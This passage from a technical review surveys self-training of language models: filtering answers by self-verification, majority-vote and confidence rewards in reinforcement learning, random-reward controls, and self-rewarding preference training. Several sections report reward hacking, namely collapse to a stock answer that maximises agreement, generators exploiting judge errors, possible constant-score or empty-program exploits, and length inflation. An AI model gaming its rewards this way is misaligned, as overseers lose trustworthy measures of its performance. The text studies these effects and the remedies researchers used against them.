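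Lee and Liang used separate benchmarks to choose among training checkpoints. The strictest filter also did best on these benchmarks in mathematics and programming, so its lead on the test was not just luck. In science, a different filter did best on them, but it gained only 2.3 points on the test, less than the unfiltered data did.

The gain also depended on the checks and on how training examples were selected. Replacing the three stages with a single question about correctness reduced the average gain in mathematics from 8.4 points to 4.9. That version also used a quarter as many checking calls. Training on every accepted solution instead of one per question also reduced the gain to 4.9 points, perhaps because questions with many accepted solutions then dominated the data.

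A filter changes which questions the model is trained on as well as which answers it learns. If few solutions to hard questions pass the filter, the training data will over-represent easy questions. A control that kept the filtered set's questions but picked a random solution to each would isolate the effect of choosing the answer.

### Better code from unfiltered samples

Unfiltered programming solutions hurt Lee and Liang's model, but they helped in another study from the same year. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, sampled one solution to each of about 10,000 programming problems. They removed only empty responses and single-line stubs, then fine-tuned the model on the rest. Nobody ran the programs, and no model judged them. All six models improved on LiveCodeBench v6:

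| Model | pass@1 before | pass@1 after | pass@5 before | pass@5 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 12.7% | 16.2% | 23.0% | 24.0% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 34.0% | 41.5% | 41.0% | 56.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 42.4% | 55.3% | 53.5% | 71.6% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 54.5% | 57.8% | 67.5% | 71.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 66.1% | 68.2% | 76.7% | 80.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 69.1% | 74.4% | 86.1% | 88.0% |

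Zhang and colleagues explored the sampling settings on this same benchmark, which may have inflated the results. Qwen3-30B-Instruct gained 8.5 points on an earlier set of LiveCodeBench problems, compared with 12.9 on this one.

They explain the gains by distinguishing two kinds of position in a program. At a "lock", only one token is right, such as the value that must follow a comparison sign. At a "fork", several tokens could each begin a valid solution, such as a loop or a recursive call. A low temperature prevents errors at locks but suppresses useful alternatives at forks, while a high temperature keeps those alternatives but allows errors at locks.

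Training can improve both because the sampler also truncates, discarding unlikely tokens. Suppose it keeps the smallest set of tokens with a combined probability of at least 90%. At a lock where the right token has a probability of 96%, the sampler keeps only that token, and the model learns to write it almost every time. At a fork with good options at 30%, 25%, 20% and 15%, it keeps all four and discards only the unlikely tokens. A higher sampling temperature also makes the probabilities of the remaining options more equal.

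Small errors add up over a long program. With 200 locks and a 0.1% chance of error at each, a program has an 82% chance of getting through all of them. Reducing the chance of error to 0.01% raises the chance of success to 98%. The model doesn't need to recognise a correct program to make this improvement. Changing the temperature alone can't produce the full improvement. Across the temperatures that Zhang and colleagues tried with the original Qwen3-30B-Instruct, pass@1 stayed between 41.3% and 43.5%.

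As a stress test, they sampled training data from that model at a temperature of 2.0 without truncation. About 62% of the outputs contained no extractable code, and many turned into multilingual gibberish partway through. Training on these outputs still raised pass@1 from 42.4% to 48.1% and pass@5 from 53.5% to 64.0%. The gain is therefore very unlikely to have come mainly from correct solutions.

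The two studies don't contradict each other on unfiltered code, because they used different models and sampling settings. Lee and Liang sampled at a temperature of 0.8, while Zhang and colleagues set the temperature and truncation separately for each model. Together, the results mean that neither a higher pass@1 nor pass@5 after self-training is enough to show that the model has learned from its own judgment.

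### Training the generator to rank answers as the judge does

Filtering uses the judge's verdicts to choose whole answers for imitation. Two related methods, RankAlign and FLORA, instead train the generator's probabilities to put answers in the same order as the judge's scores. For each pair of answers with clearly different verdicts, the training loss is:

−log σ(s⁺ − s⁻)

Here s⁺ is the generator's score for the answer the judge rates higher, s⁻ is its score for the answer the judge rates lower, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss is small when the generator ranks the pair as the judge does. RankAlign uses each answer's log probability as the score.

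Rodriguez and colleagues developed FLORA because that score also reflects how common a phrase is. They illustrated this problem with "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction". If the judge rates "oganesson" slightly above "helium" as an example of a noble gas, RankAlign trains the model to write the rarer word more often.

FLORA's correction comes from a simplified model of an agent that never gives an answer it believes to be wrong when asked for a right one, and never gives one it believes to be right when asked for a wrong one. Rodriguez and colleagues prove that such an agent satisfies:

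judge's odds that an answer is correct = r × P(answer when asked for a correct one) / P(answer when asked for an incorrect one)

Suppose the agent is 95% sure that each gas is a correct answer. When it believes an answer fits the request, it writes "helium" 40% of the time and "oganesson" 1% of the time. It then writes "helium" with probability 0.38 (0.95 × 0.40) when asked for a correct answer and 0.02 (0.05 × 0.40) when asked for an incorrect one. The ratio is 19, which equals the agent's 95-to-5 odds that helium is correct. For "oganesson", the probabilities are 0.0095 and 0.0005, and the ratio is again 19, because how often the agent writes each word cancels out.

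The factor r is 1 if the agent uses a phrase equally readily in both roles, as it does here. FLORA assumes this for real models, but Rodriguez and colleagues cannot verify it. A second version of the correction divides by the probability of the answer's text when no question is given.

They tested both versions on following instructions (IFEval), programming (HumanEval) and naming members of a category. The table shows how well the generator's corrected scores separated correct from wrong answers to the same prompt, measured by AUROC. The FLORA column gives the better of its two versions:

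| Task and model | Generator before training | Judge before training | Generator after RankAlign | Generator after FLORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, Gemma-2-9B | 0.782 | 0.784 | 0.749 | 0.851 |
| Instructions, Qwen3.5-9B | 0.693 | 0.821 | 0.754 | 0.796 |
| Programming, Gemma-4-31B | 0.729 | 0.908 | 0.869 | 0.942 |
| Programming, Qwen3.5-9B | 0.657 | 0.817 | 0.902 | 0.889 |
| Categories, Gemma-2-9B | 0.812 | 0.949 | 0.916 | 0.925 |
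| Categories, Qwen3.5-9B | 0.735 | 0.956 | 0.882 | 0.882 |

Correcting for phrase frequency can close much of the apparent gap between generator and judge without any training. In a separate comparison on IFEval, the correction raised Gemma-2-9B's AUROC from 0.575 to 0.810. In the table, that model's corrected generator already ranked answers about as well as its judge, so fine-tuning had almost nothing left to teach it from the judge's choices.

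After FLORA training, the generator ranked answers better than the original judge did in three of the six cases. It could have learned this from the labelled answers that FLORA also trains on, many of which other models wrote, but not easily from the judge's verdicts. Fine-tuning on the labelled data without the ranking loss gave Qwen3.5-9B an AUROC of 0.941 on programming, higher than either ranking method did.

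Rodriguez and colleagues scored fixed sets of answers in these experiments and didn't show that the model's most likely answer improves. A generator can rank a rare correct answer above a rare wrong one and still make the same common mistake. FLORA makes generation and judgment more consistent, but these results don't yet show that it raises pass@1 to the earlier selection accuracy.

### Whether the advantage returns

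In Song and colleagues' experiments on GSM8K, accuracy rose and the gap then almost disappeared, as absorption predicts, though formatting accounted for some of the rise and the gap was small to begin with. Lee and Liang found that their trained models roughly matched the accuracy of filtering at test time, but didn't report whether filtering those models' answers would still help.

Training also leaves less room for later improvement. Once a model stops producing correct answers that its judge rejects, a better judge can no longer select them. The fall in pass@N for large N suggests that this happened in Song and colleagues' experiments. Keeping samples from the original model would preserve those answers for questions in the training set, but not for new ones.

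Switching to a different kind of verdict after the first gap closes might allow another round of improvement. Song and colleagues found that different kinds of verdict were only weakly correlated before any training. For Qwen-2 7B on GSM8K, the three kinds separately gave gaps of 4.7, 2.4 and 2.0 points, and keeping only the answers that passed all three gave a gap of 5.5 points.

Harder questions might also reopen the gap, because the trained model would again produce a mixture of right and wrong answers. Lee and Liang suggest matching the difficulty of the questions to the model, but left this to future work. Either method would use judgment that the model already had. The judge's advantage would grow again only if training improved the judge faster than the generator. FLORA raised Gemma-4-31B's accuracy at judging programs from 71% to 88%, but it used labelled answers. None of these experiments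 shows the gap growing again when the model learns only from its own verdicts. Reward-driven training and preference training on instructions face the same limit if the judge doesn't improve along with the generator.

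## Reinforcement learning from a model's own verdicts

Fine-tuning on filtered answers teaches a model to imitate the samples it accepted. Reinforcement learning also makes the rejected samples less likely, and it draws new samples after every small update. On tasks with checkable answers, researchers can withhold the reference answers during training and use them only to measure the result.

### The loop and its rewards

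For each question, the model writes a group of samples and each sample gets a reward. The update then raises the probability of samples with above-average rewards and lowers the probability of the rest.

The most common label-free reward is agreement. A sample gets a reward of 1 if its final answer matches the majority vote and 0 otherwise. If five of eight samples agree, the average reward is 0.625, so those five are 0.375 above average and the other three are 0.625 below it. If all eight agree, no sample's reward differs from the average, so the question has no further effect on the model, whether or not the answer is right.

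A confidence reward uses the model's token probabilities, for example the probability of the whole response, its self-certainty or its entropy. Entropy is low when the model puts most of its probability on a few next tokens. The reward can also be a verdict that the model writes on each sample.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, calculate how the agreement reward changes a model's answers to a single question. If an update reaches its optimum, it multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β), where β is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the current model. With β = 1, three such updates raise the probability of a wrong majority answer from 40% to 93%.

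They prove that the model converges on the majority answer to each question, provided that this answer never changes during training, and they extend the result to confidence rewards. Rewarding agreement thus amplifies the model's existing tendencies, as the likelihood reward does in Fu and colleagues' theory.

### Gains on unlabelled test questions

In *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a model trains on the test questions themselves, without their answers. It writes 64 solutions per question, takes the majority answer as the label, and trains on 32 of the solutions. The researchers trained and tested each model separately on each benchmark. Pass@1 before and after training was:

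| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9% → 40.2% | 35.6% → 68.1% | 46.7% → 83.4% | 29.1% → 27.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9% → 46.7% | 57.8% → 69.1% | 82.3% → 89.3% | 48.1% → 53.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4.6% → 10.0% | 23.3% → 32.3% | 48.6% → 63.7% | 30.8% → 34.1% |

Training on one benchmark also improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the others. Its accuracy on MATH-500 came close to that of a copy trained on the test questions with their correct answers.

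The gains on AIME are surprising, because the initial majority vote of Qwen2.5-Math-7B was right on only 37% of the questions. Zuo and colleagues explain the gains by noting that 92% of the individual rewards were still correct. When the majority answer is wrong, any other wrong answer still correctly gets a reward of 0.

However, only about 13% of the model's answers were correct, so a rule that gave every sample 0 would have been right about 87% of the time without teaching the model anything. When the label is wrong, every sample that earns a 1 is also wrong, so the update favours a mistake. The 37% is more informative, because pass@1 would be 37% if training made the model give its initial majority answer every time. It actually reached 40.2%, or about one more question in 30.

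On AMC, a single sample from the trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored more than 20 points higher than the original model's majority vote. Zuo and colleagues attribute this to the labels improving as the model improves.

Better formatting or shorter answers may also have contributed. Before training, the 1.5B model solved only 25.9% of the easiest MATH-500 problems, compared with 36.3% of the medium-difficulty ones. Its answers to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, close to the 3,072-token limit, so many probably never finished. After training, they averaged 624 tokens and 71.2% were correct.

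### How agreement separates from correctness

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the same reward on ordinary training sets and tested it on other problems. Accuracy initially rose about as fast as in training with correct answers, and it peaked at roughly double the original model's.

On DAPO, a set of about 17,000 competition problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 updates and then collapsed. As accuracy collapsed, the reward jumped, and so did the model's divergence from its original output distribution. The collapsed model wrote an essentially random string of tokens, followed by nearly the same final answer to every question. On the easier MATH problems, accuracy also collapsed after more than two passes through the data.

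The likely course of the failure is as follows:

1. At first, the majority answer is often right, so rewarding agreement also rewards correctness.
2. The samples for easier questions come to agree. These questions then have little effect on training, and most of the remaining pressure comes from hard questions with scattered answers.
3. On a hard question, an answer can win the vote with only a few of the 32 samples. If the model tends to fall back on a stock answer when it can't solve a problem, that answer sometimes wins, and the update strengthens the habit.
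4. The habit spreads to other questions, because the same weights produce all the answers. A model that gives the same answer to everything always agrees with itself and earns the maximum reward.
5. Once all the samples agree, the differences in reward disappear, so nothing in the agreement reward pushes the model back towards solving problems.

Shafayat and colleagues observed the jump in reward and the stock answer, and point out that giving the same answer to every prompt is an optimal policy under this reward. The second and third steps are inferences about how the model reaches that policy.

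The convergence proof of He and colleagues assumes that each question keeps its original majority answer, so it doesn't predict this collapse, in which a stock answer replaces the original ones. It also can't explain how accuracy could rise well above that of the original vote, as Zuo and colleagues found. Both the collapse and the rise in accuracy require training on some questions to change the model's answers to other questions.

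Shafayat and colleagues tried three remedies for the collapse. The first was to stop training near the peak by checking accuracy on 1% of the DAPO problems, which requires correct answers for those problems. The second was to take all the labels from the original model's votes and keep them fixed. This prevented the collapse, because a stock answer could no longer change the label it had to match. Accuracy was about as high as with updated labels, which casts doubt on how much updating them helps. The third was to train only on the one-third of problems with the strongest majorities, which requires no correct answers and delayed the collapse considerably.

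*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead uses external tools to correct the vote when a wrong answer is popular, so part of the judgment comes from outside the model.

### How far label-free rewards scale

He and colleagues tested whether better settings can prevent the collapse. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO with the agreement reward and four confidence rewards, varying the sampling temperature, the batch size, the number of samples and the penalty for drift. Accuracy eventually fell under nearly all settings. With the most stable combination, it collapsed after about 1,000 updates, roughly four passes through the data.

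The way accuracy fell depended on the reward. Rewarding the probability of the whole response made the answers too short, the same bias that Huang and colleagues found when selecting by likelihood. Rewarding low average entropy led to repetition, because a model can predict repeated text with high confidence. Accuracy fell most slowly when the reward was self-certainty or majority voting.

Over 600 updates, training on 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, but with 512 or more, the model's answers increasingly agreed with each other without being correct. Shafayat and colleagues found the same stability when they trained on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. The model soon settled on one answer per problem, which left little for further updates to change. Majority voting was only somewhat more accurate after this training than before it.

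He and colleagues also measured how many updates a model goes through before fewer than 1% of its rewards are correct. Across seven models, those with higher counts gained more from ordinary training with correct answers. The researchers recommend the count as a low-compute way to choose a model for such training. Measuring it as they define it requires comparing the rewards with the correct answers, although they describe it as needing no reference answers.

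Another of their experiments raises doubts about what the early gains mean, because accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC rose even though almost every training label was wrong. They selected 32 problems on which the original model's majority answer was wrong and had more than 40% of the votes. Each label was the majority answer from only eight samples, so one or two labels were correct in a few early updates, but after 100 updates every label was wrong. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes such accidents of sampling from cases where the model's most common answer is itself wrong. Drawing more samples makes the accidents rarer but doesn't help in the other cases.

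### Random rewards as a control

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, tested directly whether a reward has to carry information. They trained several copies of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same kind of data with different rewards and measured the change on MATH-500, where the original model scored 49.4%:

| What earned the reward | Gain (points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | +29.1 |
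| The original model's majority answer | +27.1 |
| The majority answer, using only questions where it was wrong | +24.1 |
| Chance, with a probability of 50% | +21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | +13.8 |

The 27.1-point gain from majority voting is not, by itself, strong evidence that the model learned from its own judgment. Random rewards produced a gain of 21.4 points, so the votes account for at most about 6. Using only incorrect votes also produced nearly as large a gain as majority voting, where the votes were often right.

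Much of the gain came from the model writing Python code more often. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote code in 65% of its solutions, although it could not run the code. These solutions were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the others. Training with random or wrong rewards raised the share of solutions with code to over 90%. Starting each solution with "Let's solve this using Python" raised accuracy to 64.4% without any training.

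Random rewards can strengthen an existing habit because of how GRPO, the training algorithm that Shao and colleagues and Zuo and colleagues used, limits updates. GRPO ignores a push on a token's probability once the probability has moved too far in that direction, for example by more than 20% of its old value. Without this limit, the pushes from random rewards would cancel out on average, because they go up as often as down.

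A token whose probability starts at 10% can drift past either limit, 8% or 12%. Once it does, only updates that move it back towards 10% take effect. A token that starts at 90% can fall below its lower limit of 72%, but it can never reach its upper limit, which would be 108%. The limits can therefore only correct its probability upwards, so random rewards tend to reinforce what the model already does most. When Shao and colleagues removed the limits, random rewards no longer gave reliable gains.

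Another possible explanation is that the models memorised test questions. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes unreliable results in this field to test questions in the models' training data, and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that random rewards activate memorised answers. Some of Shao and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Random and wrong rewards each added 10.2 points on AIME 2024, but on AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the models' training data, every reward except the one based on correct answers changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. However, *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) used training questions that don't appear in the listed sources for Qwen2.5-Math, and concludes that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes the entropy of the output. Both explanations may be true, since reinforcing what a model does most often would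 also reinforce memorised answers.

The effect depends heavily on the model. Random and wrong rewards rarely helped Llama or OLMo models, and OLMo2-7B improved only when the reward was based on the correct answer. Shao and colleagues also repeated the test-time training of Zuo and colleagues on ten models. It consistently improved Qwen models but rarely the others. This conflicts with the 15-point gain that Zuo and colleagues report for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH-500. That model started at 36.8% in Shao and colleagues' tests and 48.6% in Zuo and colleagues' tests, so differences in prompts or settings may explain part of the disagreement.

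The starting score matters for any claim that self-reward improves reasoning. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that the gain should at least exceed what a few worked examples in the prompt achieve without training. A self-reward should also improve the model more than a random reward does under the same settings, preferably in a model that random rewards don't improve.

### Written verdicts as the reward

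Unlike a majority vote, a written verdict can reject a popular answer. Experiments by He and colleagues tested such verdicts as rewards on Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver combines given numbers to reach a target. The solver has to search for an expression that works but can check one with a single calculation. The researchers trained two Qwen3 base models on 4,000 puzzles, and each model judged its own solutions correct or incorrect to produce the reward. They used reference scores only to measure the results.

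Both models reached higher accuracy than with an entropy reward. After about 200 updates, the verdicts became less accurate as the generator began to exploit the judge's mistakes, but the verdicts' accuracy then recovered and true accuracy kept rising. The smaller base model improved with only one of two judging prompts, while its instruction-tuned version improved with both, from above 60% to above 80%.

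He and colleagues class this reward as external, alongside compilers and proof checkers, which stay reliable as a model changes. But the verdicts here came from the model being trained, and their temporary decline shows that they do not stay reliable in the same way. Countdown is also a favourable case, since a judge only has to do a little arithmetic.

### Training the judge with reference answers

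Training can also improve the judge. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, trained some copies of three Qwen2.5 models to solve mathematics problems and others only to judge their own solutions. A judge earned a reward when its verdict agreed with the reference answer. Each batch held equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions, so always giving the same verdict would earn no more than guessing.

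The table shows accuracy at solving problems, averaged over six benchmarks, and accuracy at judging solutions by another model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B:

| Model | Solving, trained to solve | Solving, trained to judge | Judging, original | Judging, trained to solve | Judging, trained to judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 20.2% | 21.7% | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3B | 28.5% | 29.5% | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
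| 7B | 38.9% | 38.4% | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Models trained only to judge solved about as many problems as those trained to solve them, and the 7B model trained to judge used about a quarter as many tokens as the one trained to solve. Chen and colleagues conclude that better judging improves solving but not the reverse. The two smaller models fit that conclusion, but the 7B model doesn't, because training it to solve problems improved its judging by 4.4 points, almost as much as the 5.0 points from training it to judge.

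Learning to judge may improve solving because a model often solves the problem while judging an answer, so rewarding correct verdicts partly rewards correct solutions. But all three models belong to the Qwen2.5 family, so a copy trained to match random verdicts would be an important control.

Singh and colleagues simultaneously trained one model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, to write programs and to compare them in pairs. Software tests determined the rewards for both tasks. The model earned a reward of 1 for a program that passed every test, and it earned a reward as a judge for scoring correct programs close to 1 and incorrect ones close to 0.

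The model could exploit this joint training in two ways. If the reward falls in proportion to the judge's error, a judge that can't tell programs apart can score every program 0.5 and always get half the maximum reward. The researchers therefore gave no reward for scores more than 0.2 from the true value. The model could also make judging easy by writing empty programs, which are obviously wrong. To prevent this, the researchers trained the judge only on pairs with at least one correct program.

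Compared with training on program writing alone, joint training raised pass@1 by 2.9 and 2.7 points on two versions of LiveCodeBench and by 8.7 points on CodeContests, another set of programming problems. Both methods used eight outputs per problem, but joint training used four of them for judging. Training the judge on the model's current programs also worked better than training it on programs collected beforehand, probably because the model's mistakes change during training.

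He et al. cite DeepSeekMath-V2, a 2025 system for mathematical proofs, as another model that learns from the outcomes of self-verification. Proofs have no final answer to check against a key, so the labels for training a judge would have to come from people, a formal proof checker or verdicts from a model. If people or a proof checker supply the labels, every reward the judge gives reflects information from outside the model.

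## Self-rewarding training on open-ended instructions

Open-ended requests, such as for a cover letter or a holiday plan, have no answer key and no final answer that could be chosen by majority vote. A model can still rate its own replies and train on the ratings, but without an answer key it is hard to measure how well this works. Most studies use GPT-4 to compare the trained model's replies with another model's, so the evaluation also relies on a language model's judgment.

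### The founding experiment

Yuan and colleagues introduced this kind of training in January 2024. They had Llama 2 70B score its own replies out of five, then trained it on pairs of the best and worst replies with direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO measures how much each reply's probability has changed relative to a frozen reference copy of the model.

"Self-Rewarding Language Models" describes three rounds of training, but the first was ordinary supervised training on human examples. The model supplied its own rewards only in the other two, which used 3,964 and 6,942 preference pairs.

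| Measure | After supervised training | After one self-rewarded round | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval win rate | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Average reply length (characters) | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
| Pairs of replies ranked as people ranked them | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| MT-Bench: mathematics, code and reasoning | 3.83 | 4.05 | 4.17 |
| MT-Bench: writing, humanities and other | 8.55 | 8.79 | 9.10 |
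| GSM8K | 60.3% | 59.3% | 57.7% |
| Natural Questions | 35.5% | 33.1% | 31.9% |

GPT-4 compares a model's replies to 805 prompts with GPT-4 Turbo's on AlpacaEval, and marks replies out of ten on MT-Bench. The AlpacaEval win rate doubled over the two self-rewarded rounds, but the replies also became more than twice as long. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that length may have contributed to the higher win rate.

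The gains varied by task. Role-play scores on MT-Bench rose from 7.65 to 8.73, while coding scores rose only from 4.10 to 4.20. On AlpacaEval, the win rate did not improve for mathematics and logical reasoning. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the training mainly helps the model use knowledge it already has.

Scores fell on seven of the nine benchmarks with answer keys during the self-rewarded rounds, though Yuan and colleagues describe performance as roughly maintained. Several of these benchmarks are scored on the probabilities the model assigns to given answers, which the training doesn't target. But GSM8K and Natural Questions require the model to write an answer, and those scores fell by 2.6 and 3.6 points.

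"Self-Rewarding Language Models" also reports a small blind comparison, by its own authors, of replies to 50 prompts. Later models had a larger advantage over the supervised baseline, which agrees with GPT-4's judgments, but the raters could see which reply was longer, and that may have influenced their choices.

### How much of the judging came from people

The model produced its own rewards in the last two rounds, but much of its skill at judging came from an earlier supervised round, which used 3,200 human-written replies and 1,630 examples of judging. To make the judging examples, the researchers had a model score replies that people had already ranked, and kept the judgments whose scores matched the human ranking.

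Before it was trained on these examples, the model ranked 65.1% of pairs in the same order as people did. The examples raised this to 78.7%, and the two self-rewarded rounds added only 3 points. That last gain is uncertain because the test covered about 190 prompts. The number of prompts on which the judge reproduced the entire human ranking rose only from about 25 to 27.

Yuan and colleagues also tried the loop without the judging examples. The model often failed to follow the scoring format, and most of its scores were 4, so the two rounds yielded only 541 and 429 usable pairs. The model still improved on the supervised baseline, but by much less.

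The training also relied on less obvious outside help. Llama 2-Chat 70B, which Meta had trained on human preferences, wrote the new prompts, and Anthropic's Claude 2 compared checkpoints to decide when to stop training. The researchers chose the judging prompt by its agreement with human rankings. This choice mattered a great deal, since the same model ranked only 26.6% of pairs correctly with an alternative five-point prompt.

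### Why later rounds gain less

The loop depends on a difference in quality between the chosen and rejected replies. When Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 11,254 replies that it had given a perfect score, without any rejected replies, it did no better than the baseline. But as training improves all the model's replies, the worst in a new batch may be nearly as good as the best.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, measured this with Llama 3.1 8B. Over four rounds, the difference in quality between chosen and rejected replies, as scored by GPT-4o-mini, shrank to a ninth of its initial size. The model's internal representations of the two replies also became more alike. The DPO update for a pair shows why this matters:

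update = β × (1 − σ(r)) × [∇log p(chosen) − ∇log p(rejected)]

Each ∇log p is the change to the model's weights that would make that reply more likely. r measures how far training has already favoured the chosen reply, σ is the logistic function, and β is a constant. If the two replies are nearly identical, the two changes in the brackets almost cancel and the model learns very little. Wang and colleagues prove that the size of the difference in the brackets is at most a constant times the distance between the two replies' representations. The constant can differ from pair to pair, so greater similarity makes a weak update likely but doesn't guarantee one.

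Two replies can also be equally good but very different. Training on such a pair produces a large update, but its direction depends mostly on the judge's errors. Suppose the judge's score for each reply has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. If the better reply deserves 0.9 points more than the worse one, the judge orders the pair correctly 90% of the time. If it deserves only 0.1 points more, the judge orders them correctly 56% of the time, and training is almost as likely to reinforce the worse reply as the better one.

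Wang and colleagues restore the contrast between chosen and rejected replies by using replies from different stages of training. They consider the original model's replies as well as the current model's when selecting the rejected reply, so it can be worse than anything the current model writes. They then train a temporary model on these pairs and use its best reply as the chosen one if it scores higher than the current model's best. After two rounds of this method, Llama 3.1 8B had an AlpacaEval win rate of 29.4%, compared with 19.7% for ordinary self-rewarding with a similar amount of compute.

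Scores can also bunch at the top of the scale. In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (Wu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), the average score the judge gave rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5 in two rounds. When all the replies to a prompt get the same score, they yield no training pair. If a judge independently gives full marks to half of all replies, four replies to the same prompt will all get full marks 6% of the time. If it gives full marks to 90% of replies, this happens 66% of the time. Averaging several scores for each reply breaks some of these ties, but the resulting differences are small.

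The third problem is length. If the judge prefers long replies, the chosen reply tends to be the longer one in each pair, and every round teaches the model to write more. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, repeated ordinary self-rewarding with Mistral-7B-Instruct. They also report AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate, which corrects statistically for differences in length:

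| Self-rewarded rounds | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.1% | 23.5% | 1,549 |
| 1 | 26.1% | 26.7% | 1,916 |
| 2 | 27.2% | 24.8% | 2,446 |
| 3 | 28.4% | 24.0% | 2,871 |

The ordinary win rate kept rising, but the length-controlled rate peaked after one round and then lost most of its gain. Yuan and colleagues didn't report a length-controlled rate, so we can't tell how much of their improvement would remain after correcting for length.

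### Training the judge as well

Ordinary self-rewarding trains the model to write better replies but never directly trains it to judge them. Wu and colleagues therefore gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct a third role, the meta-judge, which compares two of the model's judgments of the same reply and picks the more accurate one.

For each prompt, the model wrote seven replies and judged each one eleven times. The researchers took the reply whose scores varied most and had the meta-judge compare the judgments of that reply in pairs, with each pair shown in both orders. They converted the wins into Elo ratings, as in chess, and used DPO to train the model to prefer the highest-rated judgment over the lowest. They trained it on pairs of replies at the same time.

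They also controlled length when pairing replies. The chosen reply was the shortest among those that scored close to the best, and the rejected one was the longest among those that scored close to the worst. For example, if the scores for a prompt ran from 3 to 5 and the tolerance was 40% of that range, the chosen reply was the shortest one that scored at least 4.2.

The starting model in the table had already learned from the human-ranked judging examples of Yuan and colleagues. The last two columns show how often the judge agreed with people and with GPT-4 about which of two replies was better:

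| Model | Length-controlled win rate | Agreement with people | Agreement with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 25.5% | 63.2% | 61.7% |
| Meta-Rewarding, round 1 | 27.9% | 57.7% | 60.1% |
| Meta-Rewarding, round 2 | 32.7% | 66.6% | 61.6% |
| Meta-Rewarding, round 3 | 35.5% | 63.4% | 63.4% |
| Meta-Rewarding, round 4 | 39.4% | 63.0% | 64.5% |
| Self-rewarding with length control, round 4 | 35.5% | 61.5% | 64.4% |

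The replies stayed at about 2,000 characters, so length doesn't explain the higher win rate. The evidence that the judge improved is weaker. Its agreement with people peaked after two rounds and then returned to its starting level, while its agreement with GPT-4 ended slightly higher than it began. By the last round, it agreed with GPT-4 no more often than a judge trained by self-rewarding without a meta-judge.

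It is also unclear how much the meta-judge improved the replies. Self-rewarding with length control, without the meta-judge, produced 10 of the 14 points gained. Meta-Rewarding led by only 0.6 points after three rounds, and most of its final lead appeared in the fourth, when neither method was training the judge and the two used different length-control settings. On Arena-Hard, a set of harder prompts, Meta-Rewarding finished at 29.1% and self-rewarding at 27.3%, with margins of error of about 2 points.

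The meta-judge also became biased toward high scores. It chose the judgment with the higher score 63% of the time in the first round and 98% in the second. The judge therefore learned to give higher scores, which made the bunching worse. Wu and colleagues trained the judge only in the first two rounds, and report that the meta-judge's bias toward whichever judgment came first hindered progress in the third.

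Adding another level of judgment doesn't remove errors that the same model makes at every level. The survey *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira, 2026) lists shared model biases among the field's unsolved problems, along with cost and sensitivity to the prompt.

### Contradictory rewards within one model

A model trained with DPO contains a second reward besides its written verdicts. For a reply y to a prompt x, this implicit reward is:

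β × log(p(y | x) / p_ref(y | x))

Here p is the probability of the reply under the trained model and p_ref is its probability under the reference model. The reward is positive if training has made the reply more likely. If the written verdicts consistently guided training, both rewards should usually be higher for the same reply.

Zhou and colleagues found that they disagreed on about half of the pairs when they trained Mistral-7B by self-rewarding. On newly generated pairs, disagreement was 49.5% after the first round and 52.5% after the third. Two coin flips would also disagree half the time. If the two rewards pick the better reply with probabilities a and b, and their errors are independent, then:

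1 − 2 × disagreement rate = (2a − 1) × (2b − 1)

At 50% disagreement the left side is zero, so at least one of the rewards must be no better than chance. Zhou and colleagues' other results suggest that it is the written verdict. On RewardBench, a collection of reply pairs with known preferences, Mistral-7B's written verdicts were right only about 50% of the time, and those of its instruction-tuned version about 60%.

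Self-Consistent Internal Rewards adds a penalty during training when the two rewards disagree, and limits preference training to pairs on which they agree. After three rounds, the length-controlled win rate of Mistral-7B rose from 10.8% to 24.9%, while ordinary self-rewarding left it at 10.7%. Using a separate reward model trained on outside preference data raised it only to 15.9%.

The comparison changes several things at once, because the new method also uses pairwise verdicts, averages four judging prompts and penalises length. When Zhou and colleagues removed the disagreement penalty from the last round, the win rate was still 22.7%. Agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy, since both rewards can rank the same bad reply above a better one, but verdicts on RewardBench were more accurate when the two rewards agreed.

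### Judging one step at a time in mathematics

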